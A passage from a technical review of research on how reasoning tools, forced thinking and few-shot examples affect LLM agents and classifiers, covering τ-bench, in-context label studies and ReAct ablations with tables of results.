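The article's text gives slightly different figures, 0.570 for the tool with the prompt and 0.370 for the baseline, with no explanation for the difference. The best condition is far ahead either way, but if the baseline is really 0.370, the lead of the tool alone on single runs shrinks from 7.2 points to 3.4.

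If the agent in the best condition had a 0.584 chance of success on every task, it would succeed five times in a row with a probability of 0.584⁵, or about 0.07. The actual figure is 0.340, so the successes must cluster on particular tasks. The table even shows how. All its figures fit five runs of each of the 50 tasks, and if Anthropic ran the test that way, only one set of counts can produce them:

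| Tasks solved in | All 5 runs | 4 runs | 3 runs | 2 runs | 1 run | No run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 20 |
| Extended thinking | 8 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 16 |
| Think tool | 5 | 10 | 3 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Think tool and prompt | 17 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 7 | 6 |

The tool alone cut the number of tasks that the agent never solved from 20 to 13, but the number it always solved stayed at five. It raised the average mainly by making the agent occasionally solve tasks it had never solved before, which is of limited use to an airline. Anthropic writes that the improvements lasted up to five runs, but on the airline tasks only those from extended thinking and from the tool with the prompt did. With 50 tasks, the difference between five and eight always solved could easily be chance, but the rise from five to 17 is much harder to explain by chance. Some of the occasional successes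 may also be luck on faulty tasks in the original set.

### What the winning prompt contained

The prompt told the model to use the tool after every tool result, before it acted or replied, to list the rules that applied, check that it had all the information it needed, and confirm that its plan complied with the policy. Two worked examples followed. In the first, a customer wants to cancel a flight, and the notes cover whether the booking is less than 24 hours old and, if not, what the ticket class and insurance allow. Mia Li's case depends on the same rule. The second example works out baggage fees for regular, silver and gold members and lists how many certificates, credit cards and gift cards a customer may combine.

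The best-performing condition gave the model a place to reason, an instruction about when to reason, and parts of the airline's policy rearranged as checklists. Anthropic did not test the checklists without the tool, or the tool with a general instruction and no airline examples. It also didn't give the prompt to a model that used extended thinking, so the test can't show how much of the gain came from reasoning. Most of the gain appeared only when Anthropic added the prompt, and the model may have benefited mainly from seeing the relevant rules sorted by type of request.

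The shop tasks give a cleaner comparison because the tool had no special prompt there. The tool itself made the agent slightly more consistent. Single-run success rose from 0.783 to 0.812 and pass^5 from 0.583 to 0.626, equivalent to solving 72 of the 115 tasks every time instead of 67. Extended thinking did slightly worse than the baseline at every value of k, with a pass^5 of 0.548. Anthropic suggests that the shop's simpler policy leaves less need for guidance on how to think.

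On SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix bugs in real software, a version of the tool improved results by an average of 1.6%. Anthropic compared 30 runs with the tool to 144 without it, and a difference that large would rarely arise by chance. But here too the tool's description included advice, telling the model to brainstorm several fixes for a bug, then assess which were simplest and most effective.

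Anthropic found no benefit when the agent needed only one tool call or several independent ones, or had few rules to follow. Anthropic later added a note to the article recommending extended thinking over the tool in most cases, because extended thinking had improved, but included no new τ-bench results. Developers who switch would still be wise to keep the checklists, since nothing in the original test suggests that the checklists work only with the tool.

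### A thought before every step

Claude could choose when to use the tool. In *Thinking Is Not Telling*, Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) instead required agents to record a thought before every step. They used Anthropic's tool description without the airline examples. They ran five models on the shop and airline tasks and on phone tasks from another benchmark, ToolSandbox, with three runs in each setting. The figures below are pass^2 in percent, first without the tool and then with forced thinking.

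| Model | Shop | Airline | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3 → 45.5 | 30.0 → 19.3 | 30.2 → 31.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.5 → 52.5 | 31.3 → 40.7 | 37.7 → 35.6 |
| GPT-5 | 64.8 → 56.2 | 42.7 → 32.0 | 15.8 → 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 59.7 → 46.1 | 34.7 → 35.3 | 30.8 → 29.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 51.6 → 55.7 | 31.3 → 27.3 | 27.7 → 25.2 |

Forced thinking lowered pass^2 in ten of the 15 comparisons. It also lowered average success in ten, though the average usually changed less than pass^2. For the four models that got worse on shop tasks, average success fell by four to eight points and pass^2 by eight to 14. GPT-4.1 gained nine points on airline tasks but lost 11 on shop tasks, so the effect varied by task even within one model. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b are reasoning models, so forced thinking may have repeated work they already did.

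Li and colleagues also varied the amount of thinking by telling the model either to answer intuitively or to analyse the problem at length. More thinking did not reliably improve the results. It also did not lengthen the agent's messages to the customer, which is where Li and colleagues look for an explanation.

### What the agent tells the customer

In one shop task, a customer wants to return some items and cancel a garden hose from a larger pending order. The shop can cancel only whole orders. Without the thinking tool, GPT-4o explained this and asked how she wanted to proceed, and she decided to keep the order. When forced to think first, it noted her requests privately and asked her to confirm the reason for cancelling the hose. She confirmed without knowing that the rest of the order would be cancelled too.

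The second conversation lacked what Li and colleagues call information disclosure, which means telling customers what they need to know before they decide. This includes correcting false beliefs, listing options, stating constraints, explaining consequences and passing on useful facts from the database. In failed runs, the agent most often left out corrections and constraints.

To test whether the missing information caused the failures, they matched 214 failed runs that had forced thinking with successful runs on the same tasks without it. In each failed run, they rewrote the last message that asked the customer for a decision before the agent changed the database, then let the conversation continue from there.

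| Added to the message | First database change corrected | Task rescued |
|---|---|---|
| Padding with no new information | 6.1% | 19.0% |
| The failed run's own thoughts | 6.5% | 15.4% |
| Information from the successful run's message | 11.7% | 20.3% |
| Thoughts from a successful run with forced thinking | 16.4% | 25.6% |

Adding the missing information nearly doubled the share of runs in which the agent's next change was right, but it had little effect on the final outcome. Rerunning the failed tasks with only padding added rescued 19% of them, probably because any rerun gives the agent another chance. Adding the missing information rescued barely more. For DeepSeek on the shop tasks, it rescued fewer than padding did, 11.6% against 25.9%. Poor disclosure therefore explains some wrong actions but few of the overall failures.

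The second row of the table also weakens the idea that the agent's thoughts contained the important facts but it didn't tell the customer. If that were so, passing its thoughts on to the customer should have helped more than padding did. The thought in the garden hose case doesn't mention the whole-order rule either. Thinking may have failed there because the agent focused on which details it still had to collect.

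The remedy is a short addition to the system prompt, which tells the agent to interact actively and disclose as much as possible about the database and any changes to it. Average success over the shop and airline tasks changed as follows:

| Model | No tool | No tool, disclosure prompt | Forced thinking | Forced thinking, disclosure prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.78% | 60.61% | 52.32% | 57.58% |
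| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 64.65% | 64.85% | 59.19% | 62.63% |

Adding the disclosure prompt reversed much of the decline caused by forced thinking, and GPT-4o's pass^2 on airline tasks rose from 19.3% to 33.3%. But neither model did better with forced thinking and the disclosure prompt than with no additions. For agents without the tool, the prompt did not reliably improve consistency either. It raised GPT-4o's pass^2 by about a point on the shop tasks and lowered it by almost three on the airline tasks.

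Rewording the tool helped less. One version prompted the model to reason about the database and its next action, and another about what the user needed to know. GPT-4o did better with the second and DeepSeek with the first, but both models still scored lower with either version than without the tool. So a developer who wants an agent to explain the rules to customers should ask for that directly rather than expect more thinking to produce it.

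### Reasoning inside a conversation

Conversation can also make reasoning harder. In *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026) gave eight models the same 800 travel problems both as self-contained questions with the data attached and at the end of conversations in which an assistant had already searched for trains, hotels or restaurants. The problems involved details such as ticket prices, opening hours and distances, and the assistant had no tool that could solve them.

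Most models scored between 0.87 and 0.97 on the self-contained questions, but all did substantially worse in conversation. In one example, the customer asks for the last train that will arrive before sunset. The prompt gives sunset as 19:57, and the model correctly picks the 17:59 departure when it sees the question alone. In the conversation, it tells the customer that the sun sets at 21:20 and recommends a train that arrives at 21:27, which is after even that incorrect sunset time.

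Kartáč and colleagues read through the answers and found that models in conversation tended to answer first and justify afterwards. This order defeats the purpose of chain-of-thought, because a model can't use steps it hasn't written yet. The models sometimes made up data to support their answers. They also applied rules backwards, for instance by charging a customer 33% of the fare instead of taking 33% off. Some models didn't attempt the task, and instead said they lacked the ability or a suitable tool, or asked for clarification they didn't need.

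Spreading the request over several turns lowered scores the most. Telling the model to act as a service assistant lowered scores for about half of the models, and removing the tools from the prompt often helped. An instruction to take more time over questions that require reasoning improved some scores but left a large gap, and it did not make the answers longer. Apparently the models kept to the short style of a service conversation even when the prompt told them to take more time.

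These results strengthen the case for letting a model reason privately, since it could write out the fare calculation and still send the customer a short reply. Kartáč and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning models work this way, but consider them too slow and costly for most live service. Their tests also used a fixed conversation and scored only the final answer, whereas the agents in *Thinking Is Not Telling* had to find out what the customer wanted and change a database. Private reasoning may well improve the fare calculation without improving how agents handle those conversations.

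### Reasoning that leads to worse actions

Some agents have too many tools to list in a prompt, so they must search for the right ones. In *ToolSearcher*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2026) tested such agents on 765 requests with a library of about 16,000 tools. They scored the agents by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and unnecessary tools. Turning on built-in reasoning lowered the scores of three Qwen models, from 0.443 to 0.392 for Qwen3-14B, from 0.423 to 0.388 for Qwen3-32B, and from 0.461 to 0.268 for Qwen3.6-27B.

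In one request, someone planning a family holiday in Thailand wanted both dive sites and top-tier accommodation. A good agent searches for diving tools and then for accommodation tools. An agent that first reasons about family holidays in general might write a broad query that finds neither. Dai and colleagues suggest that reasoning adds related ideas to the search and draws it away from the functions the task needs, though they did not test this by editing the queries.

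They also trained two smaller models to write a plan before each search. These models had lower F1 than models trained without plans, and their plans often just paraphrased the request. However, one of the two, Qwen3-4B, found exactly the right set of tools slightly more often with planning (33.1% of cases) than without it (31.6%).

Whether reasoning helps also depends on which part of a system does it. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one model, the orchestrator, plans the work and assigns tasks to three helper models that search the web, run code and read files. They switched reasoning on and off separately for the orchestrator and the helpers, all copies of Qwen3-8B.

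| Which models reason | GAIA (research with tools) | GPQA (science questions) | AIME (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7% | 42.4% | 20.0% |
| Helpers only | 15.8% | 41.9% | 25.0% |
| Orchestrator only | 23.0% | 58.6% | 55.0% |
| All | 24.8% | 58.6% | 55.0% |

Reasoning by the orchestrator brought most of the gain. It also cut the average number of tool calls per question from 2.7 to 1.1. Accuracy rose as the calls fell, despite the risk that an agent that reasons its way to an answer will skip a search it should have made. The time saved on calls nearly offset the time spent reasoning, so the orchestrator's reasoning added only 0.6 seconds per question. Reasoning by the helpers added 6.1 seconds, because each of their calls included its own chain of thought, and it lowered accuracy slightly on GPQA. Żywot and colleagues conclude that helpers gain little or nothing from reasoning,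 though their results are slightly more favorable than that, with gains of three points on GAIA and five on AIME when only the helpers reasoned.

Physical control shows a similar split between planning and execution. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (Peng, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a simulated home, where they saw through a camera and moved by commands such as "rotate left 30 degrees". When Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus reasoned before each action, they got better at describing what they saw and at planning tasks such as putting an object in the fridge, but worse at turning the camera to centre an object and at moving to within a metre of a target.

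Peng and colleagues suspect that lengthy reasoning interferes with simple movements that a model would otherwise get right. But in their comparison of 15 models, the best at centring an object was OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model. It succeeded 64.2% of the time, compared with 7.5% for GPT-4o. The two models differ in more than reasoning, but o3's result makes it unlikely that reasoning generally prevents precise movement. The harm may come from how particular models reason about angles and distances.

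### Reasoning only at some turns

If reasoning helps with plans and can hurt simple actions, an agent might do best to reason only at certain turns. In *When Should Agents Think?*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) first measured how long a piece of reasoning stays useful. They took successful runs by Qwen3.5-9B on science experiments and online shopping, deleted all reasoning after a chosen turn, and kept the actions and their results. Then they had the model generate each later action four times and counted how often the new actions matched the original.

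Some reasoning supported only the next action, while some supported several more. For example, an early decision to heat a substance and then measure its temperature might cover several steps. The experiment probably slightly overstates how many actions a piece of reasoning can support, because the model could also infer the plan from the earlier actions, which stayed in its input.

Generating actions over and over is expensive, so Cheng and colleagues looked for a cheaper signal. For each original action $a_j$, they calculated how much less likely the model found it once the reasoning was gone:

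$$d_j = \ell(a_j \mid \text{with the reasoning}) - \ell(a_j \mid \text{without it})$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability of the tokens in the action. A small $d_j$ means the model would probably still choose the same action. The procedure tries deleting the reasoning at each turn of a run, starting from the second. It accepts a deletion only if $d_j$ stays below a set limit for the current action and every later one. This keeps reasoning that seems unnecessary when the model writes it but matters later.

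Cheng and colleagues then trained the model on the shortened runs and used reinforcement learning to teach it to stop reasoning at the turns the procedure had marked. The table compares this model with one that was trained in the same two stages but kept all its reasoning.

| Test | Turns without reasoning | Success, full → selective | Reasoning tokens per task, full → selective |
|---|---|---|---|
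| ScienceWorld (experiments) | 69.7% | 74.6% → 73.3% | 2,073 → 1,403 |
| WebShop (shopping) | 55.7% | 52.0% → 53.4% | 2,702 → 535 |
| AppWorld (phone and web apps) | 52.2% | 65.3% → 65.1% | 3,545 → 1,900 |
| DeepSearch (research questions) | 5.8% | 35.8% → 35.0% | 2,163 → 822 |

Success rates hardly changed, so the main benefit was lower cost. How often the model could skip reasoning depended heavily on the task. On research questions, it still reasoned briefly at almost every turn, presumably because each search returned something new to interpret.

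A developer who can change only the prompt can't copy this training, and the prompt-based alternatives in the same study did little. Untrained Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on 18.5% of the ScienceWorld tasks with ReAct-style reasoning and 19.6% with a think tool. On the other three tests, the think tool lowered its success by 1.6 to 3.5 points. An instruction to reason sparsely gave equally mixed results. The model seems to need training to judge when to think. Larger models may judge this better, and Cheng and colleagues noticed that several of them already skipped reasoning at some turns.

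### Keeping earlier reasoning in view

An agent can rely on earlier reasoning only if the software keeps it. Reasoning takes up a lot of the limited space in a model's input, so some systems delete it after each turn and keep only the messages, tool calls and results. In these systems, if Mia Li's agent has worked out how long she has left to cancel, it may have to do so again when she replies.

In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B scored about 3–5% higher on multi-turn conversations in BFCL, a collection of tool-calling tasks, when their earlier reasoning stayed in the input. The think tool's thoughts also remain in the log, which may partly explain why it helped in Anthropic's shop test and extended thinking did not, but Anthropic did not compare the two on this point.

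The gain from reasoning is modest next to the other effects that Liu and colleagues measured. Changing only the random seed shifted multi-turn scores by up to about 3%, so they averaged each result over three seeds. Presenting the conversation as separate messages in the model's own format, instead of pasting the whole history into one message, raised scores by 6–8%. Adding a few instructions about multi-turn tasks to the system prompt improved Qwen3-4B at least as much as reinforcement learning typically improves models. A developer who turns on reasoning and also changes the prompt or message format can easily credit reasoning with a gain that came from the other changes.

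## What does a model learn from examples in its prompt?

The effect of worked examples, such as the two in Anthropic's best airline prompt, is easier to isolate on tasks with a single answer, because a researcher can change the examples' labels and count how many of the model's answers change.

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt, with no change to its weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) popularised the idea with GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They called a prompt zero-shot if it contained only an instruction, one-shot if it added one example, and few-shot if it included as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100. Later studies often call three examples few-shot. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with a few-shot prompt. One solved trivia question rarely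 contains the answer to another, so the examples probably helped in some other way, perhaps by showing that the answer should be a short name.

### Recognising a task or learning a new one

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes task recognition from task learning. In task recognition, the examples show the model which familiar task the developer wants, and the model relies on what it learned in training. In task learning, the model works out a new rule from the examples.

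Changing the labels can separate the two. Suppose a prompt contains four hotel reviews and asks for the sentiment of a fifth, "We will certainly come again."

| | Correct labels | Random labels | Swapped labels | Made-up labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The room smelled of smoke." | negative | negative | positive | bar |
| "Wonderful staff." | positive | negative | negative | foo |
| "I want my money back." | negative | positive | positive | bar |
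| "Our best holiday in years." | positive | positive | negative | foo |
| **Fifth review, if the model only recognises the task** | positive | positive | positive | a guess |
| **Fifth review, if the model only learns from the pairs** | positive | a guess | negative | foo |

Random labels remove the rule that links inputs to labels, while swapped labels reverse it. Most of the studies below score answers against the true labels, so a model that follows swapped examples perfectly gets 0%. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) instead counts the swapped answer as correct, so the same model would get 100%.

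### Random labels cost little

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) put 16 examples in each prompt and replaced their correct labels with random ones. They tested six models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, though they ran the two largest on only six of these. Scores typically fell by no more than five points (on average, 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice), and most of the benefit of having examples remained.

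The researchers then changed other parts of the examples. Replacing the texts with unrelated sentences usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the text, but the drop was at most two points when the researchers instead chose the label that made the text most likely. Texts without labels, or labels without texts, were hardly better than no examples. Most of the benefit therefore came from the kind of text, the set of possible labels and the format that paired each text with a label, all of which help a model recognise the task.

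Random labels are a fairly mild test, because about half of them are right by chance when there are only two possible labels. When every label was wrong, the six-billion-parameter GPT-J lost nearly ten points in classification, though it still did better than with no examples. On one set of financial sentences, it lost nearly 14 points even with random labels.

### Larger models follow the labels

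Pan and colleagues compared models of many sizes and found that, with random labels, accuracy hardly changed with model size or the number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3, with 350 million parameters, beat guessing by about ten points with eight examples. But when numbers or letters replaced the meaningful labels, accuracy rose steeply with model size. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with these abstract labels as with the normal ones. Small models can therefore recognise a task, but learning a new mapping from inputs to labels depends much more on scale.

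Tests with swapped labels led to a similar conclusion. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% with correctly labeled examples and 22.5% when every label was swapped. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the model had largely adopted the reversed rule. The GPT-3 models fell only to about 50%. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%, but versions with extra training in following instructions never fell clearly below 50%. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability to follow swapped labels.

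More recent small models also struggle with swapped labels. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave Llama 3.1 8B eight examples on each of eight tasks:

| Task | No examples | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% |
| Topic of news articles | 76.0% | 85.6% | 43.9% |
| Whether two questions mean the same | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% |
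| Average of eight tasks | 69.5% | 79.3% | 52.8% |

On film reviews, the swapped examples affected the model's answers, but it didn't follow them consistently. On the question pairs, wrong examples still raised accuracy by 31 points, probably because they mainly helped the model recognise the task. Krishna Kumar concludes that examples refine what a small model already knows but cannot redefine its labels.

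That conclusion may depend on the number of examples. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a model learned swapped labels for financial news, but needed many more examples than to adopt a persona. *Reassessing the Role of Chain-of-Thought in Sentiment Analysis* (Zheng, Zhao and Li, 2025) found that reversing the sentiments in the examples changed more of Gemma-2-27B's answers when there were more examples. Agreement with its original answers was 0.81 with four examples and 0.69 with 12. If a company's codes use words against their ordinary meaning, such as "low" for the most urgent complaints, switching to neutral names is probably safer than trying to redefine the words with a handful of examples.

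### What happens inside the model

A transformer moves information between positions in a text through components called attention heads. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues described a type called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. The following year, Hendel, Todd and their colleagues showed that a handful of heads can carry a compact description of the task, called a task vector or function vector, from the examples to the new question.

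Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how such parts work together when three models with three to four billion parameters label sentences as "foo" or "bar". The process resembles looking up an entry in a table:

1. About 20 heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence, such as "complaint", at the position of the label that follows it.
2. At the new sentence, about 90 heads in the upper layers look for positions with a matching class and copy their labels.
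3. A separate signal lets this copying go ahead only if some label has appeared more than once.
4. About two dozen other heads push against whichever label came last.

To test each step, Gao and Gao ran a model on two nearly identical prompts and copied part of its internal activity from one run to the other. In Qwen3-4B, when the only difference between the prompts was that "foo" and "bar" were swapped, the label information that the upper layers read accounted for 86% of the change in the answer. When they changed the class of one example sentence, the stored class accounted for about four fifths of the effect. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class made almost no difference.

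This comes close to observing task learning directly, although only for two labels and at most 12 examples. When the labels were real words, the same kinds of heads accounted for the examples' influence on the answer, while the influence of the words' ordinary meaning came from elsewhere in the model. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) also attributes recognition and learning to different heads, which could explain why a model can do one without the other.

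### Order, balance and format

When Gao and Gao disabled the heads that push against the last label, the models favoured that label. Zhao and colleagues described this recency bias in 2021, along with biases towards the label that appears most often in the examples and towards words that are common in general. The order of the examples can therefore matter, and Lu and colleagues found that order alone could change accuracy by up to 30% in some models.

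Calibration is a remedy for these biases. The developer runs the prompt with an empty input such as "N/A" in place of the new review. A model without bias should then find both labels equally likely, so any preference must come from the prompt or the words themselves. Dividing by that preference corrects the real answer:

$$q(y \mid x) \propto \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid \text{N/A})}$$

Here $p$ is the model's probability for label $y$, $x$ is the review and $q$ is the corrected probability. Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 for the empty input and 0.6 for a real review. The corrected probability of "positive" is 0.39, so the answer changes to "negative". The method needs access to the model's probabilities, and it assumes that the bias is about the same for every input.

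Some apparent effects of examples come from how the answers are graded. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, a dataset of school arithmetic problems. When a strict program accepted only answers in the dataset's notation, accuracy rose from 3.0% with one example to 81.1% with 16. When they asked the model to restate its final answer as a number, accuracy on the same problems fell slightly, from 86.9% with one example to 84.5% with 16. The extra examples had taught the model the notation but had not improved its arithmetic.

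### More examples, better or worse?

Modern models can accept hundreds of examples in a prompt, which sometimes helps. In *Team Unibuc* (Marchitan, Creanga and Dinu, 2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash had to list the emotions that readers would attribute to the writer of a short text. Its F1 score was 0.69 with six examples, 0.76 with 500 and 0.77 with 600. These scores come from only 116 texts, so the gain from 500 to 600 examples could easily be chance. The final system scored 0.75 on the larger test set.

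Marchitan and colleagues looked at cases where the models disagreed with the official labels and usually found the models' reasoning convincing. Hundreds of examples may have helped because they showed how these annotators judged emotions, which no model could work out from the text alone. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not help. The best technique can differ between models. Schmitt, Schwerk and Lempert (2026) found in *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* that examples worked best for GPT-4o-mini, while chain-of-thought worked best for Gemini 1.5 Flash on irony detection.

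Even a few examples can also worsen a model's performance. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) asked five models to sort 200 news articles into four categories. The table shows F1 scores by number of examples.

| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
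| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

One example greatly improved Llama 3.1 8B's performance, but eight undid nearly all of the gain. The two larger Llama models did best with no examples. The experiment's design probably explains part of this. Three or fewer examples can't cover all four categories, so a model may infer that the missing ones are unwanted. Dwivedi and Soni also sorted the examples by category, so a prompt with eight ended with two from the same category, which may cause recency bias. A developer who mixes the order and covers every category might see much smaller losses.

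### Models that already know how to reason

Prompts originally included worked solutions to get models to reason at all. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* that strong models, such as the larger Qwen2.5 versions, no longer need them for mathematics. On GSM8K, prompts without examples usually did as well or better once the researchers corrected a scoring error that had made examples seem helpful. The scoring program took the last number in a reply as the answer, but models without examples often put the answer in a box. Older and weaker models, such as Llama 2 7B, still did better with examples. Replacing half of the words in the examples with "XXX" made little difference to Qwen2.5-72B, which suggests that it mostly ignored them.

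Pushkin and colleagues found that worked solutions could also do harm, depending on who had written them. The table shows GSM8K accuracy, with the best result for any number of examples:

| Prompt | Mathstral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 83.8% | 88.6% | 67.3% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 86.1% | 90.9% | 81.4% |
| Examples from the dataset | 74.2% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
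| The model's own step-by-step solutions as examples | 85.5% | 91.6% | 84.4% |

Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics, lost almost ten points with the dataset's solutions but did well with its own. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that human-written examples make a model imitate an unfamiliar style while solving the problem. For all three models, a five-word instruction worked better than the dataset's examples. *TEMPER* (2026) reports a similar drop in average score on GSM8K across open models, from 80.9% without worked examples to 74.9% with them.

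In *DeepSEA* (2026), a test in Southeast Asian languages, three examples that showed only final answers lowered scores in mathematics and science, probably because the models copied the format and skipped their reasoning. For most models, three examples improved question answering and summaries, where the format mattered more.

Reasoning models can lose accuracy when given examples, even excellent ones. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested five reasoning models by showing them detailed DeepSeek-R1 solutions to problems similar to each test question. On the AIME 2025 competition problems, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6–16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On hard science questions, three examples lowered it by only 4–8%. In *Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning under altered rules, DeepSeek-R1 fell from a perfect score to between 0.88 and 0.98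 when given examples, though Qwen 2.5 72B still scored at least 0.97.

Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to models copying steps from problems that only look similar and not carrying over the method that would have helped. In one case, the question required that no occupied chair have occupied chairs on both sides. The example showed how to turn such a rule into a list of forbidden patterns, but the model instead worked as if no two neighbouring chairs could be occupied.

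Their illustration of copying is less convincing, because the copied idea is correct. The model took from an example the idea of splitting the digits 1 to 8 into two groups that each sum to 18, and applied it to eight-digit multiples of 22. The digits sum to 36, and in a multiple of 11 the two sums of alternate digits must differ by a multiple of 11. With these digits, that is possible only if both sums are 18.

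As a remedy, Wang and colleagues had the model compare the example with the question, note which methods might transfer, and then solve the question without the example in view. GPT-4.1's score on AIME rose from 34% to 48%, or about four more problems out of 30, while the reasoning model o1-mini gained only 2.7 points.

These findings seem to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' evidence that strong models ignore examples, but Wang and colleagues chose examples that closely resembled each question, which makes copying more likely. Similarity can also help if the examples resemble the question in structure. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) tested how well models find simple explanations for a set of observations. Eight worked examples improved accuracy on harder questions when the examples were as complex as the questions, but much simpler examples brought no significant gain.

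Examples can still help capable models with a task that is new to them. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) placed a fruit on every square of a hidden grid and showed the model a random walk as a list of fruits. The model then had to name the fruit two squares to the right of a given fruit. Both open and commercial models had failed at this task in earlier work. Adding solved examples from other grids, with the fruits in different places, to the prompt improved the results of nine models from seven families.

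The researchers could read the grid's layout from the models' internal activity equally well with and without examples in the prompt, so the examples had not given the models a better representation of it. The examples did change where the layout was represented in that activity. Erasing the representation then harmed the answers more, so the models were making more use of it. Examples also helped when their grids had a different shape from the one in the question.

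## Do examples help agents on tasks unlike the examples?

An example for a classifier pairs one text with one label, while an example for an agent usually records a whole run: what the agent saw, how it reasoned, which tools it called and what they returned. (The examples in Anthropic's "think" tool prompt were shorter and contained only notes about the rules.) A recorded run can teach an agent the exact form of each command, a sensible order of steps and what an error message looks like. It also contains many details that apply only to one customer or room, and the agent has to work out which ones those are.

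ReAct, the method of alternating thoughts and actions, originally relied on such examples. Shunyu Yao, later the lead author of τ-bench, introduced it with colleagues in 2022. One of their tests was AlfWorld, a text game set in a household. The agent sees only the objects at its current location, so it has to search. In one example, it must put a spray bottle on the toilet:

1. The agent writes a thought: it needs to find a spray bottle, which is probably in a cabinet or on the countertop, so it will start with cabinet 1.
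2. It goes to cabinet 1 and sees a cloth, a bar of soap and a soap bottle.
3. It goes to cabinet 2, finds the spray bottle and writes that it should take it next.
4. It takes the bottle, goes to the toilet and puts it there.

AlfWorld has six kinds of task: putting an object somewhere, putting two objects somewhere, and cleaning, heating, cooling or examining an object. For every new task, the ReAct prompt contained two examples of the same kind. If the task was to put a soap bottle somewhere, for example, both examples showed an object being put somewhere. This is easy to overlook because all six kinds take place in the same household and share most of their commands.

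### Moving or replacing the reasoning

In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) changed one part of these examples at a time. They tested two versions of GPT-3.5 on 134 tasks, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on 60 tasks.

One version of the examples had all the thoughts at the start, as in ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, and left out details that only a search could reveal. Another replaced the thoughts with a stock prompting phrase that contained no information about the task. A third had no advice on what to do next, but included two invalid actions and the game's reply, "Nothing happens." The table shows success rates.

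| Model | Original ReAct | Thoughts at the start | Stock phrase | Two invalid actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6% | 46.6% | 30.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.7% | 61.9% | 41.0% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4 | 23.3% | 43.3% | 36.6% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6% | 50.0% | 30.0% | 53.3% |

The three OpenAI models gained 17 to 20 points when the thoughts came first. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that ReAct works because it alternates reasoning with action. The stock phrase did these models little harm and may have helped GPT-4. After writing a thought, GPT-3.5 Instruct chose an invalid action 40% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so 80% of the time.

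Verma and colleagues conclude that neither the position nor the content of the reasoning explains ReAct's performance. That fits the results for the OpenAI models better than those for Claude 3 Opus, which solved 34 of the 60 tasks with the original examples but only 18 with the stock phrase, and also 18 when the thoughts only explained why earlier actions had failed. So the content of the reasoning apparently affected the performance of the model that did best with the original prompt. Smaller differences in the last two rows mean little, since four tasks make a difference of almost seven percentage points.

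### Examples of another kind of task

Changing which tasks the examples solved had the largest effect. The researchers either replaced one or both examples with examples of a different kind of task, or gave the model six examples, one for each kind of task.

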